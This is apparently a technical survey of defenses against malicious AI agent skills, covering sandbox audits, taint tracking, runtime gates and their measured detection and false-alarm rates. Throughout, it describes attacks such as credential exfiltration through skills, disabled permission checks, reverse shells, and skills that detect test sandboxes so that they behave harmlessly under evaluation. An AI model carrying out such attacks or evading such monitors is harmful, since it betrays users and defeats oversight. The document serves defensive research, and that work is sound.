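| Falsified content | Reads a source, writes a document, changes the document again before sending it | Skill that adds a standard disclaimer | The facts and figures match the source |
| Disabled safeguards | Changes the agent's settings or stops a check, then does something the check would have blocked | Installer that pauses a check during set-up | The check comes back on, and only the installation happened in between |

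**Data sent out** is the best-covered category, with 36 of the 60 test cases that Gao and colleagues built. A skill can send data out without contacting an unusual server. The weather tool on ClawHub did fetch forecasts and email them, so its user would have expected network traffic, and the email skill that copied in the attacker used the user's own mail provider. A skill can also send data out without opening a file. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a finance skill that routed every query through the attacker's server, including the share symbols and portfolio identifiers that the user typed. A rule that triggers only when a skill opens a credential file would miss this.

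Downloading and running a program is worth logging, even though it isn't one of the five harms, because Gao and colleagues define harm by effect and a download is only a means. The same attention study examined 82 malicious skills with hidden payloads, and malicious installers were the largest group, with 34. A legitimate skill that installs a PDF library also downloads a file, makes it executable and runs it. The difference usually appears afterwards, since a PDF library doesn't need to open the browser's saved passwords.

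**Destructive change** includes deleting files and redirecting or rewriting a code repository. Ransomware reads each file, writes an encrypted copy and deletes the original. A skill that compresses old documents to save space would leave the same reads, writes and deletions in the log, in the same order. A monitor would have to check whether the user can still open the results, or hold back the deletions until someone approves them.

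**Weakened access** may do no damage during the run. An attacker might not use a new login key until days later, from another machine, so a log that ends with the run would show the key being added but not the harm. The two prediction-market skills went further and connected the attacker to a live shell. The operating system would show a shell process that holds a network connection and keeps running after the search has finished. Remote-support and debugging tools do this too, but a user who asked for market prices did not ask for remote support or debugging.

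**Falsified content** leaves the least evidence in the logs. In the sample log of the report run, `report.pdf` had the same hash when the harness wrote it and when the proxy saw it leave, so nothing changed it in between. A different hash would be worth checking, although a tool that compresses or signs PDFs also changes the hash. If the skill's instructions bias the model while it is writing, there is only one version of the file and the events match those of an honest run, so someone has to compare the report with the sales figures. Even when Guo and colleagues tried to produce such attacks, only 69.3% of their attempts passed verification.

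**Disabled safeguards** can remove the records that a monitor depends on. Liu and colleagues found three skills that used a Claude Code option to skip all permission checks. A harmless skill might use the same option to run automated tests in a disposable container, where nobody is present to answer the prompts. They also found a skill that barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. This leaves no event to log, because the agent never asks. Gao and colleagues detect changes in this category by comparing the workspace files before and after the run. This method can detect a changed settings file, but not a check that the skill turns off and back on during the run.

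None of the five covers waste, such as a loop that runs up the bill for model calls, which time limits address.

### Order, data flow and the task

A single suspicious event proves little, since 605 skills showed a warning sign but were not confirmed as malicious. Yang and colleagues found that many false alarms in skill scanners occurred because the scanner flagged a sensitive operation, such as reading a credential, without considering whether the skill needed it.

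Combining events helps, but the published evidence for particular combinations is weaker than it may appear. Liu and colleagues report that credential harvesting and sending data out occur together in 58 of the 157 skills, and that harvesting roughly doubles the odds of sending (an odds ratio of 2.24). They take the combination as a sign of intent. But they calculated these figures only among malicious skills, so the figures don't show how often harmless skills do both.

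The harmless report run does both, because its script reads the mail password and then connects to the mail server. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a process reads a credential and then sends data would flag every monthly report. A more useful rule for stolen data has three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. **Order.** The process read the sensitive file before it sent the data. If a script finished its only upload before it opened the key file, the key can't have been in that upload.
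2. **Data flow.** The data sent contains something from that file. Matching hashes can show this for a file sent unchanged. Taint tracking, which labels sensitive data when a program reads it and follows the label from there, can also work after compression or encryption if it sees every step.
3. **Poor fit with the task.** The task doesn't call for that data to go to that destination.

The report run meets the first two conditions because the script sends the password to the mail server to log in. It doesn't meet the third, because the password goes to the service it belongs to. In the malicious version, the credential file goes to Dana, which isn't necessary for the requested task of mailing her a sales report. A backup tool also reads sensitive files and then sends their contents, so only the third condition distinguishes it from a malicious skill.

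The other categories need the same three kinds of information in a different form. Data flow, for example, means knowing whether the run created the files it deleted, or where a new login key came from. Order is often the easiest to check, because the log already has timestamps. Fit with the task is the hardest, because it requires the user's request and some judgement about what the request covers.

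Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a skill's behaviour with its documentation. This is useful because 115 of their 157 malicious skills did something that the documentation gave no hint of, but an attacker can defeat the comparison by documenting the attack. The ClawHavoc skills announced their download under "Prerequisites", and the altered presentation skill listed its backup script among the steps, so both would have matched their descriptions. Comparing the behaviour with the user's request is safer because the attacker doesn't write the request.

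However, requests are often vague. "Tidy up this project" doesn't specify which files the agent may delete, and a nightly backup may run without a request. In such cases, someone has to write down beforehand what the skill may do, or the monitor has to prompt the user.

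## Running a skill in a sandbox first: Runtime Skill Audit and SkillDetonate

A registry, a company or a cautious user can run a skill in a sandbox before anyone installs it. The sandbox contains only fake files and credentials, so a theft does no damage. The test can take minutes because nobody is waiting for the result. Two systems published in 2026 test skills this way. Runtime Skill Audit writes tasks meant to bring out a skill's suspected behaviour, then has a language model judge the trace. SkillDetonate follows sensitive data through the run and applies fixed rules. Each caught nearly nine in ten malicious skills, either in its main test or on real malware. But if a registry ran either system on every skill it lists, most of the alarms would be false.

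### What reading the files leaves open

Registries mostly rely on scanners that read a skill's files without running them. Yang and colleagues tested six such scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through reviewing another skill's files. With the model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own scanner flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

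When scanners that use a language model missed an attack, they had usually detected it but rated the finding too low or dismissed it on review. This accounted for 64% to 90% of misses, depending on the scanner. Skill-vetter most often dismissed a finding because the skill's folder contained no code that carried out the malicious instruction. But an agent can follow an instruction to download and run a program without any code in the folder. Among the false alarms, the largest group of findings (36%) concerned access to credentials or local data. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued the key.

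A scanner that only reads a skill's files can't tell whether suspicious code will ever run or what data it will find. Such scanners also often miss disguised malicious skills. Running the skill helps with both problems, because a skill that steals data has to read the data and send it somewhere, however its code looks.

### Runtime Skill Audit: tasks written for one skill

Generic test tasks miss many attacks because a malicious skill can be harmless under most conditions. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a file organiser with a hidden rule that sends JSON files away "for review". The skill does nothing wrong in a folder of holiday photos, but if the folder contains `auth.json`, it sends the user's login data to a stranger.

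The audit therefore begins with a risk profile of the skill. A language model reads the skill's files and an ordinary scanner's findings, then infers which of OpenClaw's tools the skill might use. It groups the tools by effect, such as file access, shell commands, web access and the agent's long-term memory. The profile also lists the skill's apparent purpose, the sensitive data it might reach and any known attack patterns it resembles, but it doesn't include a verdict at this stage.

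The system then writes tasks based on the profile. Each task includes a request that an ordinary user might make, the files that must exist beforehand, and limits on time and network access. For the file organiser, the request could be to tidy a project folder that contains a fake `auth.json`. OpenClaw runs the task in an isolated environment with only this skill enabled.

Test runs often fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing file, and treating a failed run as a clean one would let malicious skills through. If a run stops before it reaches the behaviour under test, another model diagnoses the failure and picks a repair from a fixed list, such as adding a file, allowing network access or extending the time limit. The task is then retried, up to a set number of attempts. If a skill needs something the sandbox lacks, such as a Gmail account, a fake command stands in for it and records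 how the skill tries to use it.

The trace contains the agent's messages, its tool calls with their results, the files it read and wrote, network requests, changes to its memory, errors and refusals. A model then checks whether the agent completed the task, whether the run reached the suspected behaviour and whether anything in the trace amounts to misuse. It gives one of four verdicts and cites the events that support it:

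- *Benign executed:* the agent completed the task without any security-relevant side effects.
- *Harmful executed:* the agent carried out harmful actions.
- *Harmful blocked:* the agent recognised harmful behaviour and refused to carry it out.
- *Uncertain:* the trace is incomplete or doesn't support a confident judgement.

A skill counts as malicious if the trace shows harmful behaviour, even when the agent refuses to carry it out. Lan and Xiao give the example of `report-brief-sync`, a skill that supposedly tidies up report notes. The agent read SKILL.md and then two scripts. One script was written to check the notes for words such as "archive", piece together the path to the agent's own login file and prepare to send that file to a remote server. The agent refused to run it, so nothing left the sandbox, and the verdict was "harmful blocked".

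The verdict is correct, but its evidence was the text of a script, which a file scanner could also have read. Lan and Xiao don't report how many of their detections were like this, so it is unclear how much the audit gains from running skills and how much from having an agent read the files with a task in mind.

The test of Runtime Skill Audit used 50 malicious skills, based on two earlier benchmarks, and 50 harmless ones from OpenClaw's public ecosystem. The audit caught 44 of the malicious skills (88%) and flagged 4 of the harmless ones (8%), so 90% of its verdicts were correct. The best of six file scanners gave the correct verdict on 77% of the skills. When that scanner also used a language model, it caught 98% of the malicious skills but flagged 90% of the harmless ones.

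The audit's false-positive rate is less certain than its detection rate, partly because four false alarms among 50 harmless skills are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. These skills may also have been unusually easy to recognise as harmless. Lan and Xiao sorted them into general assistance, memory, files and system tasks, with no category for network, payment or email skills, although those three categories held 31 of the 50 malicious skills. A legitimate skill that emails reports, for example, would have been a harder test.

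The result also depends on the information the system is given in advance. Lan and Xiao gave it a collection of common attack patterns and lessons from ten earlier runs. Without these, it caught 82% of the malicious skills and flagged 16% of the harmless ones.

In a separate test, an attacker rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds, choosing each new version for its ability to fool two file scanners. The scanners soon caught none of the skills, while the audit still caught 19 or 20 in every round. The test doesn't show how well the audit would catch skills rewritten to fool it.

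### SkillDetonate: following the data

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology developed SkillDetonate, which they describe in *Cloak and Detonate*. It relies on taint tracking, the labelling method mentioned earlier, which security researchers have long used to study ordinary malware. The tracker copies the label on sensitive data to anything made from that data, and raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a forbidden destination, such as an unknown server.

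Copying the label reliably is hard, especially with an agent. Suppose a script prints a password, and the model reads it and then writes a command that contains the password in another form. A tracker that monitors files and programs has no record of how the model turned one text into the other, so it loses the label. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) reports that paraphrased secrets got past a taint tracker for this reason.

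SkillDetonate avoids the problem by keeping real secrets away from the model. Every attempt to open a file goes through a virtual file system, which is software that controls what the program receives. If the program opens one of the skill's own files, it gets the real content. If it opens a file on a list of sensitive files, such as an SSH key, it gets a marker such as `#data1` instead. For other files outside the skill's folder, it gets a "file not found" error. The model can't paraphrase a secret it never receives, and if the marker later appears in one of its commands, SkillDetonate can trace it to the original file.

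Scripts can still compress or encrypt a marker until it is unrecognisable. SkillDetonate therefore also records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and uses them to build a graph of files and processes. The following invented example shows how the label would spread:

1. A process running `collect.py` opens the SSH key and receives `#data1`. The process now has the label.
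2. It writes a compressed copy to `cache.bin`. The file gets the label, although the marker is no longer readable in it.
3. A second process, running `sync.py`, opens `cache.bin` and gets the label too.
4. This process sends data to an unknown server, and SkillDetonate reports a violation.

This works for any kind of compression or encryption because the label follows the files and processes, whatever happens to the bytes. But the label can spread too far. If a process reads a key and then writes an unrelated log file, the log gets the label too. SkillDetonate also follows individual values within a process, which helps when a script encodes a secret and sends it without saving a file.

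Some skills write new instructions while they run, for example by unpacking a second instruction file. SkillDetonate treats any file created in the skill's folder as part of the skill. When a new instruction file appears there, SkillDetonate gives its text to the agent in the same session, as if the file had been there from the start.

Two rules determine the verdict, without a language model. The confidentiality rule forbids sending labelled data to any server that isn't on an allow-list. The integrity rule applies once the agent has read the skill, and it forbids the skill from causing writes outside permitted folders or installing or running programs from untrusted sources. Together, the rules can catch theft, many destructive changes and new login keys, but not a report with false figures saved in a permitted folder.

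The confidentiality rule checks the order of events and the flow of data, but it relies on a fixed list of servers instead of judging whether an action fits the task. It would struggle to tell the report-mailing skill from its malicious twin, because both send sensitive data to the same mail server. If the mail password and the stolen credential file are both on the sensitive list, the rule flags both skills when the server isn't on the allow-list and neither when it is. An administrator could separate the two by leaving the mail password off the sensitive list, but then the rule would miss a skill that stole the password.

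### How well SkillDetonate worked, and what taint tracking added

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on a synthetic set of 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the malicious versions and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. It caught 89.3% on a third disguise that they had not designed, which brought the average over all four forms to 94.8%. They left out attacks that work by deceiving the user, such as the ClawHavoc skills that asked people to paste a command into the terminal.

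SkillDetonate was also tested on 622 real malicious skills from ClawHub, again in three forms. It caught 87.3% overall and between 84% and 91% in each form. A widely used file scanner from Cisco caught 98.6% of the originals but only about 10% of the disguised copies. The 622 skills came from the same collection of 703 that Yang and colleagues reduced to 193 by removing duplicates, so many of them are probably duplicates too. The 87.3% is therefore a fair estimate of the detection rate for malware that attackers uploaded to ClawHub in bulk, but weaker evidence about the variety of attacks that SkillDetonate can handle.

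Ji and colleagues then switched off taint tracking, so SkillDetonate checked only whether a skill did something sensitive, such as opening a protected file or connecting to a server, and not whether protected data reached the server.

| Version of SkillDetonate | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without taint tracking | 95.8% | 16.0% |
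| Without following new instructions | 74.7% | 0.7% |

Taint tracking barely changed the detection rate, but without it SkillDetonate raised eight times as many false alarms. This makes sense because many useful skills also handle sensitive data, without sending it anywhere it shouldn't go. When SkillDetonate didn't follow new instructions, detection fell from 95.3% to 30% for the skills that unpacked their instructions during the run, and hardly changed for the rest.

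A later experiment also found that evidence from a run reduces false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had the same group of models judge 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, varying the evidence the models saw. With only the skill's files, the models caught 54 malicious skills and flagged 21 harmless ones. With the record of a sandbox run as well, they caught 63 and flagged 5. Adding a file scanner's results raised the number caught to 68, still with 5 false alarms.

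One of those five shows that a model can misjudge a skill even with good evidence. The skill looked up research papers, and its sandbox score was below the malware threshold. The model still classified it as malicious because the skill's instructions included a command to download and run an installer, and its code sent an API key to the service that needed it.

### Why a clean run proves little

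When SkillDetonate missed a real malicious skill, it was usually because the agent read the harmful instruction but did something else, so the attack left no trace in the system calls. In other cases, the attack needed something that was absent, such as an account, an API key or a server that the attacker had since shut down. The few remaining skills ran past the limit of 900 seconds per skill.

A cautious agent can make the first problem worse. If the agent in the sandbox refuses a malicious instruction, SkillDetonate has nothing to detect and the skill passes. A user whose agent runs on a more obedient model could then install the skill and be attacked. Runtime Skill Audit handles this case better because it counts a refusal as evidence against the skill, if the refusal appears in the trace. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, which would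 be safe in a sandbox with no real data. Such an agent would resemble the tools that malware analysts use to make a program run every path in its code.

Attackers can also try to detect the sandbox, as ordinary malware has done for years, for example by checking for signs of a virtual machine. They can write a skill that tells the model to judge whether the environment looks like a test and to do nothing harmful if it does. SkillDetonate's markers might reveal the sandbox, because a script can check whether a file that should contain an SSH key contains `#data1` instead. More realistic fake secrets would be harder to spot.

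Better-designed tests can reduce the first two kinds of miss. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) first searches the skill's files for suspicious behaviour, then creates the conditions that should trigger it, such as a decoy credential where the skill would look. It runs each task with and without the skill, and with and without the decoy. If the agent deletes a folder only when the skill is on, the skill is the likely cause. On two mixed benchmarks, the full method caught about 95% of the malicious skills and flagged 2% to 4% of the harmless ones. When it ran tasks without guidance from the files, it caught only 4% to 8% of the malicious skills. The sandbox therefore depends heavily on file analysis to decide what to test, and running the skill then shows whether the suspicion was right.

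A test should therefore have a separate result for behaviour that it failed to trigger. Li and colleagues label a skill "unresolved" in this case, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) likewise does not count a failed attempt to reproduce an attack as evidence that a skill is harmless. SkillDetonate has only two verdicts, "malicious" and "safe", so it labels a skill that did nothing in the sandbox "safe", when "no violation observed" would be more accurate.

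### What the rates mean for a whole registry

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes SkillDetonate's 2% false-positive rate as low enough for a check that runs once, at installation. Someone who installs 20 skills would see less than one false alarm on average, so the rate is acceptable for them. It is much less acceptable for a registry with tens of thousands of skills, nearly all harmless, where it could produce hundreds of false alarms.

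The 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed among 98,380, or about one in 627, allow a rough estimate. If *p* is the share of malicious skills, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table applies the published rates to this population. It includes skill-vetter, the best file scanner in Yang and colleagues' test, for comparison.

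| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% | 138 | 7,858 | 1.7% |
| SkillDetonate | 87.3% | 2% | 137 | 1,964 | 6.5% |
| Skill-vetter, files only | 93.0% | 6.3% | 146 | 6,188 | 2.3% |

Reviewers would have to examine about 58 flagged skills to find one malicious skill with Runtime Skill Audit, compared with about 15 with SkillDetonate. The two systems catch almost the same number of malicious skills, so the difference comes almost entirely from their false-positive rates. Runtime Skill Audit would need a false-positive rate of about 0.14%, or one harmless skill in 700, for half of its alarms to be correct. A test with 50 harmless skills is too small to establish a rate that low.

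In the same calculation, SkillDetonate would have a precision of about 7% with its rates from the synthetic set. Without taint tracking, its precision would fall to just under 1%, and it would raise almost 16,000 alarms.

These estimates depend on the number of malicious skills, which is uncertain. The 157 are a confirmed minimum under Liu and colleagues' definition, because they ran only the 4,287 skills that their file search had flagged. Their test probably missed about 80 malicious skills among those, and including them would raise the precision to 2.6% for Runtime Skill Audit and 9.5% for SkillDetonate. Using Yang and colleagues' stricter count of 95 would lower it to 1.1% and 4.0%, but most alarms are false under all three counts.

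The test rates may not carry over to a real registry either. SkillDetonate's 87.3% comes from real malware, but its 2% comes from the harmless skills in the synthetic set, because Ji and colleagues did not test harmless skills from the wild. Skill-vetter's figures come from another collection, so its apparent lead over Runtime Skill Audit may only reflect an easier test. Skill-vetter might also catch fewer malicious skills if attackers disguised them. A more direct approach is to measure precision in real use, as Snowflake and OpenAI did with their monitors.

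A registry can improve its odds and save a great deal of time by scanning the files first and running only the suspicious skills. SkillDetonate needs about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. One machine testing all 98,380 skills in turn would need 174 days and about 1.4 billion tokens. Testing only the 4,287 candidates would take it less than eight days. *SkillsMetric* (2026) recommends a similar order, with a fast file scan for every skill, a language model for the doubtful ones and a sandbox as the last layer. However, a malicious skill that passes the first scan never reaches the sandbox.

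With the filter, SkillDetonate would flag 137 malicious skills and only about 83 harmless ones, which in theory raises its precision from 6.5% to 62%. The real figure would probably be much lower, because the harmless skills that the filter picks out handle credentials or download programs, and those are the most likely to cause false alarms in the sandbox. Liu and colleagues confirmed only about one in five of the candidates that their simpler sandbox test flagged, which is a more realistic guide. A registry could manage that workload, but there would be too many false alarms for a system that removes skills automatically.

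## Checking each action during the run: SkillGuard, allow-lists and RuntimeTickets

A gate checks each action it covers during the real run, before the action takes effect. It can therefore stop an attack that failed to trigger in the sandbox test, which ends before anyone uses the skill for real work. It can also take account of what the user asked for. But the agent has to wait for each decision, and a wrong refusal interrupts someone's work.

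Three recent systems define forbidden actions differently. SkillGuard forbids actions outside the skill's permitted capabilities. An allow-list forbids sending data to any destination that isn't on a fixed list. RuntimeTickets forbids any send that the current task doesn't need. The malicious report skill is hard to catch with the first two definitions, because it uses the same capabilities as the harmless version and sends everything to the same address.

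### Capabilities, destinations and tasks

Pan and colleagues developed SkillGuard, in which each skill has a manifest. This file lists the skill's capabilities, such as reading files, posting data to the web or installing packages, and marks each one as allowed, denied or subject to the user's confirmation. It can also limit a capability, for example to files in the project folder. Before every tool call, a hook translates the call into a capability and looks it up in the manifest. If the capability isn't listed, SkillGuard blocks the call.

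Shell commands need a further check because one command can start a script that does almost anything. After the ordinary check, a small read-only agent reads the command and any scripts it refers to, then lists the capabilities they need. In one example, a skill for editing Word documents contained a malicious instruction to run `file_backup.py`, a script that would have uploaded the document to an attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the manifest didn't include posting to the web. SkillGuard also blocks a command if the analysis fails, but if the check itself times out, the result depends on the harness.

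An allow-list controls where data may go. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses one to confine MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Each server runs in a container that starts with no privileges. It can then access only the folders, environment variables and internet hosts allowed by its manifest and the user's approvals, and firewall rules block all other connections. In one test, a malicious server offered Google Maps searches but replaced Google's address with another while running, and the firewall blocked the connection.

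AgentBound stopped nine attacks that needed a forbidden file, command or destination. After start-up, it added less than a millisecond per operation. It could not stop attacks that stayed within the permissions. In one such attack, a time server's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool.

Gao and colleagues based the allow-list in their experiments on AgentBound's network rules. This list has a fixed set of destinations and a limit on the total amount sent in one run, both the same for every task. Their own system, RuntimeTickets, starts from the same list and narrows it for each task. If the user asks the agent to send one report to Dana, RuntimeTickets forbids every other message, including a second one to Dana.

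### Writing rules by hand: AgentSpec

Someone has to write down what a gate should forbid. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for this purpose. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Their introductory example concerns an agent that can make bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
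end
```

The trigger is an attempt to make a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition is true if the recipient isn't a family member. In that case the agent pauses and asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider its plan. A rule with several conditions applies only if all of them are true. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead, whereas an allow-list blocks anything that isn't on it.

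Such rules are quick to check. For an agent that writes code, checking the conditions took 2.8 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for the agent's whole run. The rules are also easy to read and audit, but they cover only the kinds of harm their author anticipated.

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions. They gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, and it wrote a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% only without two categories in which none of the agent's 58 programs contained the flaw under test. Reviewers then judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result is weak evidence that AgentSpec would stop attacks nobody foresaw.

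Having a model write the rules saves effort but produces rules that are too narrow or too broad. One rule against deleting important configuration files covered only the files named in the model's examples. Another, for a household robot, banned pouring any liquid, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

Rules about individual operations can also miss failures that depend on the meaning of the work. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with three default rules covering destructive deletion, uploads and access to system files. According to the paper, these rules were not aimed at the kinds of failure in its test set, such as an agent that rewrites its own goal.

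### What a gate can and cannot enforce

No gate can enforce certain policies, however good its rules are. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider characterised exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Such a mechanism has a record only of the actions so far. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, it can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that something bad must never happen.

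Let *P* be the set of runs that a policy permits. *P* is a safety property if every forbidden run reaches a point from which no continuation could bring it back into *P*. A gate can enforce the policy by refusing the action that would take the run to that point.

"Send at most one email" is such a rule, because the second email breaks it whatever happens afterwards. "Send nothing after opening the credential file" is another, but enforcing it requires the gate to keep a record of earlier actions. No gate can guarantee that the report eventually reaches Dana. The agent might always send it later, so no action marks the point of failure. A deadline would create such a point, but the gate could only report that the deadline had passed, because it can't stop time from passing.

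Rules about information are even harder to enforce. Suppose the email must reveal nothing about the credential file. Strictly, checking this requires comparing two runs to see whether the email would have been the same if the file had contained something else, but a gate observes only one run. Taint tracking instead uses a stricter rule about where labelled data may go in a single run. A gate can enforce that rule, but the rule can also block harmless messages.

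Schneider's result concerns gates that can only stop the run. A gate that can also suppress or insert individual actions can enforce somewhat more, but every gate needs control over the relevant action. A gate at the tool call can stop `send_report.py` from starting, but blocking the second email while letting the first one through requires a gate at the network.

### How RuntimeTickets decides

RuntimeTickets places its gate at the network and uses a language model only before the run. In the following steps, the "host" is the operator-controlled system that runs the agent.

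1. **Fixing the outer limits.** The host has a general list of destinations that tasks may use and a budget for the amount sent in one run. For the task at hand, it also specifies the permitted delivery: one recipient, a program called a validator that checks the content, and a maximum amount.
2. **Proposing a ticket.** A model reads the task, the host's limits and the numbered lines of SKILL.md, which the request marks as untrusted. It proposes a "ticket", which lists the destinations the task needs and the conditions that every send must meet. For each condition, the model cites the lines of SKILL.md that it addresses. The model doesn't read the helper scripts.
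3. **Checking the ticket.** Ordinary code rejects any destination outside the host's list. It then tries the ticket on sample sends. The ticket must allow a valid delivery to the recipient, and it must refuse both invalid content and a valid delivery to anyone else. If every attempt fails, the run falls back on the host's general limits.
4. **Freezing it.** The host ties the ticket to this task and this exact version of the skill. Nothing in the run can change it.
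5. **Checking each send.** The agent's container has no route to the internet except through a proxy and a separate channel to the model. The proxy submits every connection to the gate, including connections from helper scripts.

For a send *e*, the ticket sets three conditions:

- **Recipient:** *r*(*e*) = *s*, where *r*(*e*) is the actual recipient and *s* the permitted one.
- **Content:** *c*(*x*(*e*)) is true, where *x*(*e*) is the content and *c* the validator.
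- **Amount:** *n*(previous sends) + *n*(*e*) ≤ *L*, where *n* measures the amount and *L* is the maximum. Only sends that the gate allowed count as previous sends.

The gate **denies** a send if no permission in the ticket covers it, if it exceeds the host's budget or if it breaks a condition. It **defers** the send if it can't check a condition, for example because the content is encrypted. Otherwise it **allows** the send. A deferred send doesn't leave the machine unless the host resolves the doubt, perhaps by asking the user.

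Hostile text in SKILL.md could mislead the model in step 2, but it can't give the skill more access than the host's general limits allow, because the code in step 3 can only remove destinations from the host's list or add conditions to it. Misleading text could still make the ticket too strict, so the sample sends include a valid delivery. During the run, the gate checks only the facts about each send, not the text that led to it.

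### The malicious report skill at each gate

Suppose the malicious `send_report.py` mails the report to Dana, then mails her the workspace's credential file in a second message. The host's list includes Dana's address, and the proxy can read outgoing mail. The task permits one message to Dana, containing the sales report. The table shows what each gate would probably decide. For AgentSpec, it assumes an invented rule that prompts the user about recipients outside the company.

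| Gate | What it checks | Report | Credential file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, with the invented rule | The command and Dana's address | Allowed | Allowed |
| SkillGuard | The capabilities that the command and script need | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow-list | The destination of each message | Allowed | Allowed |
| RuntimeTickets | The recipient, content and amount of each message | Allowed | Denied |

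AgentSpec's rule doesn't apply, because Dana works at the company. SkillGuard decides only once, before the script starts. The harmless script already needs to read files, use a secret (the mail password) and send data, so the malicious one needs no new capability. A manifest that named the permitted files could expose the difference if the model reading the script detected the extra file. Limiting the script to the project folder wouldn't help, because the credential file is inside it.

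The allow-list checks only the destination, and both messages go to a permitted one. AgentBound is stricter overall because its container also restricts which files a program can open. If the credential file weren't available inside the container, the script couldn't steal it. But AgentBound confines MCP servers, whereas this script runs in the agent's own shell.

RuntimeTickets denies the second message because its content isn't a sales report and because the report has already used up the one permitted message. If the script sent the credential file first, the content check alone would stop it. The refused message wouldn't count towards the limit, so the report could still go out afterwards. If the script encrypted the credential file so that the proxy couldn't read it, the gate would defer the message.

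Other versions of the attack are harder to handle. If the script attached both files to one message, a strict validator would refuse the whole message, and Dana wouldn't receive her report. If the script hid the credentials inside the PDF, a validator that checked only the file format would let them through. The protection therefore depends on how precisely the validator defines a valid report.

### The experiment with 60 pairs

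Gao and colleagues built 60 pairs of malicious and harmless skills from two public collections. For 48 pairs, they took a harmless skill from Skill-Inject and inserted one of that collection's published attacks, which often changed only one line. The other 12 pairs came from MalSkillBench, a collection by Guo and colleagues. Gao's team ran two file scanners on all 60 pairs. Cisco's scanner let through 18.3% of the malicious skills and held back 20.0% of the harmless ones. NVIDIA's let through only 1.7% of the malicious skills but held back 53.3% of the harmless ones.

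The researchers tested the gates on a much smaller selection. They first ran each malicious skill twice without a gate and kept the pairs in which the agent attempted the attack at least once and the harm was an outbound message. They ran these pairs on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, each with a DeepSeek model and a Kimi model. Every message went to a server they controlled. SkillGuard needs hooks that these two programs don't offer, so the researchers tested it separately on Claude Code with the Kimi model.

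| Test and gate | Attempted attacks let through | Malicious runs with a successful attack | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw and Hermes Agent: no gate | 100% | 27.5% | 0% |
| OpenClaw and Hermes Agent: allow-list | 75.0% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| OpenClaw and Hermes Agent: RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code: no gate | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Claude Code: allow-list | 100% | 11.1% | 0% |
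| Claude Code: SkillGuard | 100% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Claude Code: RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attack counts as attempted only if the agent or a script tries to make the malicious send. In nearly three quarters of the malicious runs without a gate, this never happened. The first column is therefore a better measure of the gates, since the second also depends on how readily the agent followed the malicious instructions.

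RuntimeTickets made no errors, but the test was small. The published percentages and significance tests imply that only 11 of the 60 pairs were used in the main test, that the allow-list let through six of eight attempted attacks, and that RuntimeTickets was tested against only seven or eight. Stopping eight out of eight attacks is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a third. In an analysis that counted each pair once, the difference between RuntimeTickets and the allow-list fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

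The allow-list's 75% depends on which destinations the researchers permitted. They included stand-ins for the two that the attacks named most often, to represent an attacker who uses a service the organisation already trusts. A shorter list, or attacks that used unfamiliar servers, would have produced a lower figure, so the 75% is not an estimate of how allow-lists perform elsewhere. The test does show that an allow-list cannot stop an attack through a permitted destination. When the attack used the task's own recipient, every attempt passed the allow-list and none passed RuntimeTickets.

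The allow-list blocked two harmless runs because of their budgets, not their destination. Each run had used up its budget, probably on invalid uploads, before it sent a valid result. RuntimeTickets refuses invalid uploads, so they don't use up the budget.

RuntimeTickets' record on harmless runs also depends on how the researchers counted blocked runs. A run counted as blocked only if the gate refused a valid delivery to the right recipient and let no other valid delivery through. Refusing something else a skill needed, such as a download, wouldn't count. There is no sign that such refusals did much damage, though, because harmless runs delivered their results 68.4% of the time with RuntimeTickets and 66.7% without a gate.

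The tasks also suited RuntimeTickets because skills delivered their results over unencrypted connections, which the validator could always read, while the attacks from Skill-Inject used encryption. Real services nearly always encrypt their traffic, so unless the proxy could decrypt it, the gate would defer a harmless report as well as a stolen file.

The host also fixed the permitted delivery before the model saw the task, by supplying the recipient, the validator and the amount. The model only had to restate these as conditions and link them to lines in SKILL.md, and a simple template could probably have done much the same. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for the gate than for a model's ability to work out what a task needs, especially from a vague request such as "tidy up this project".

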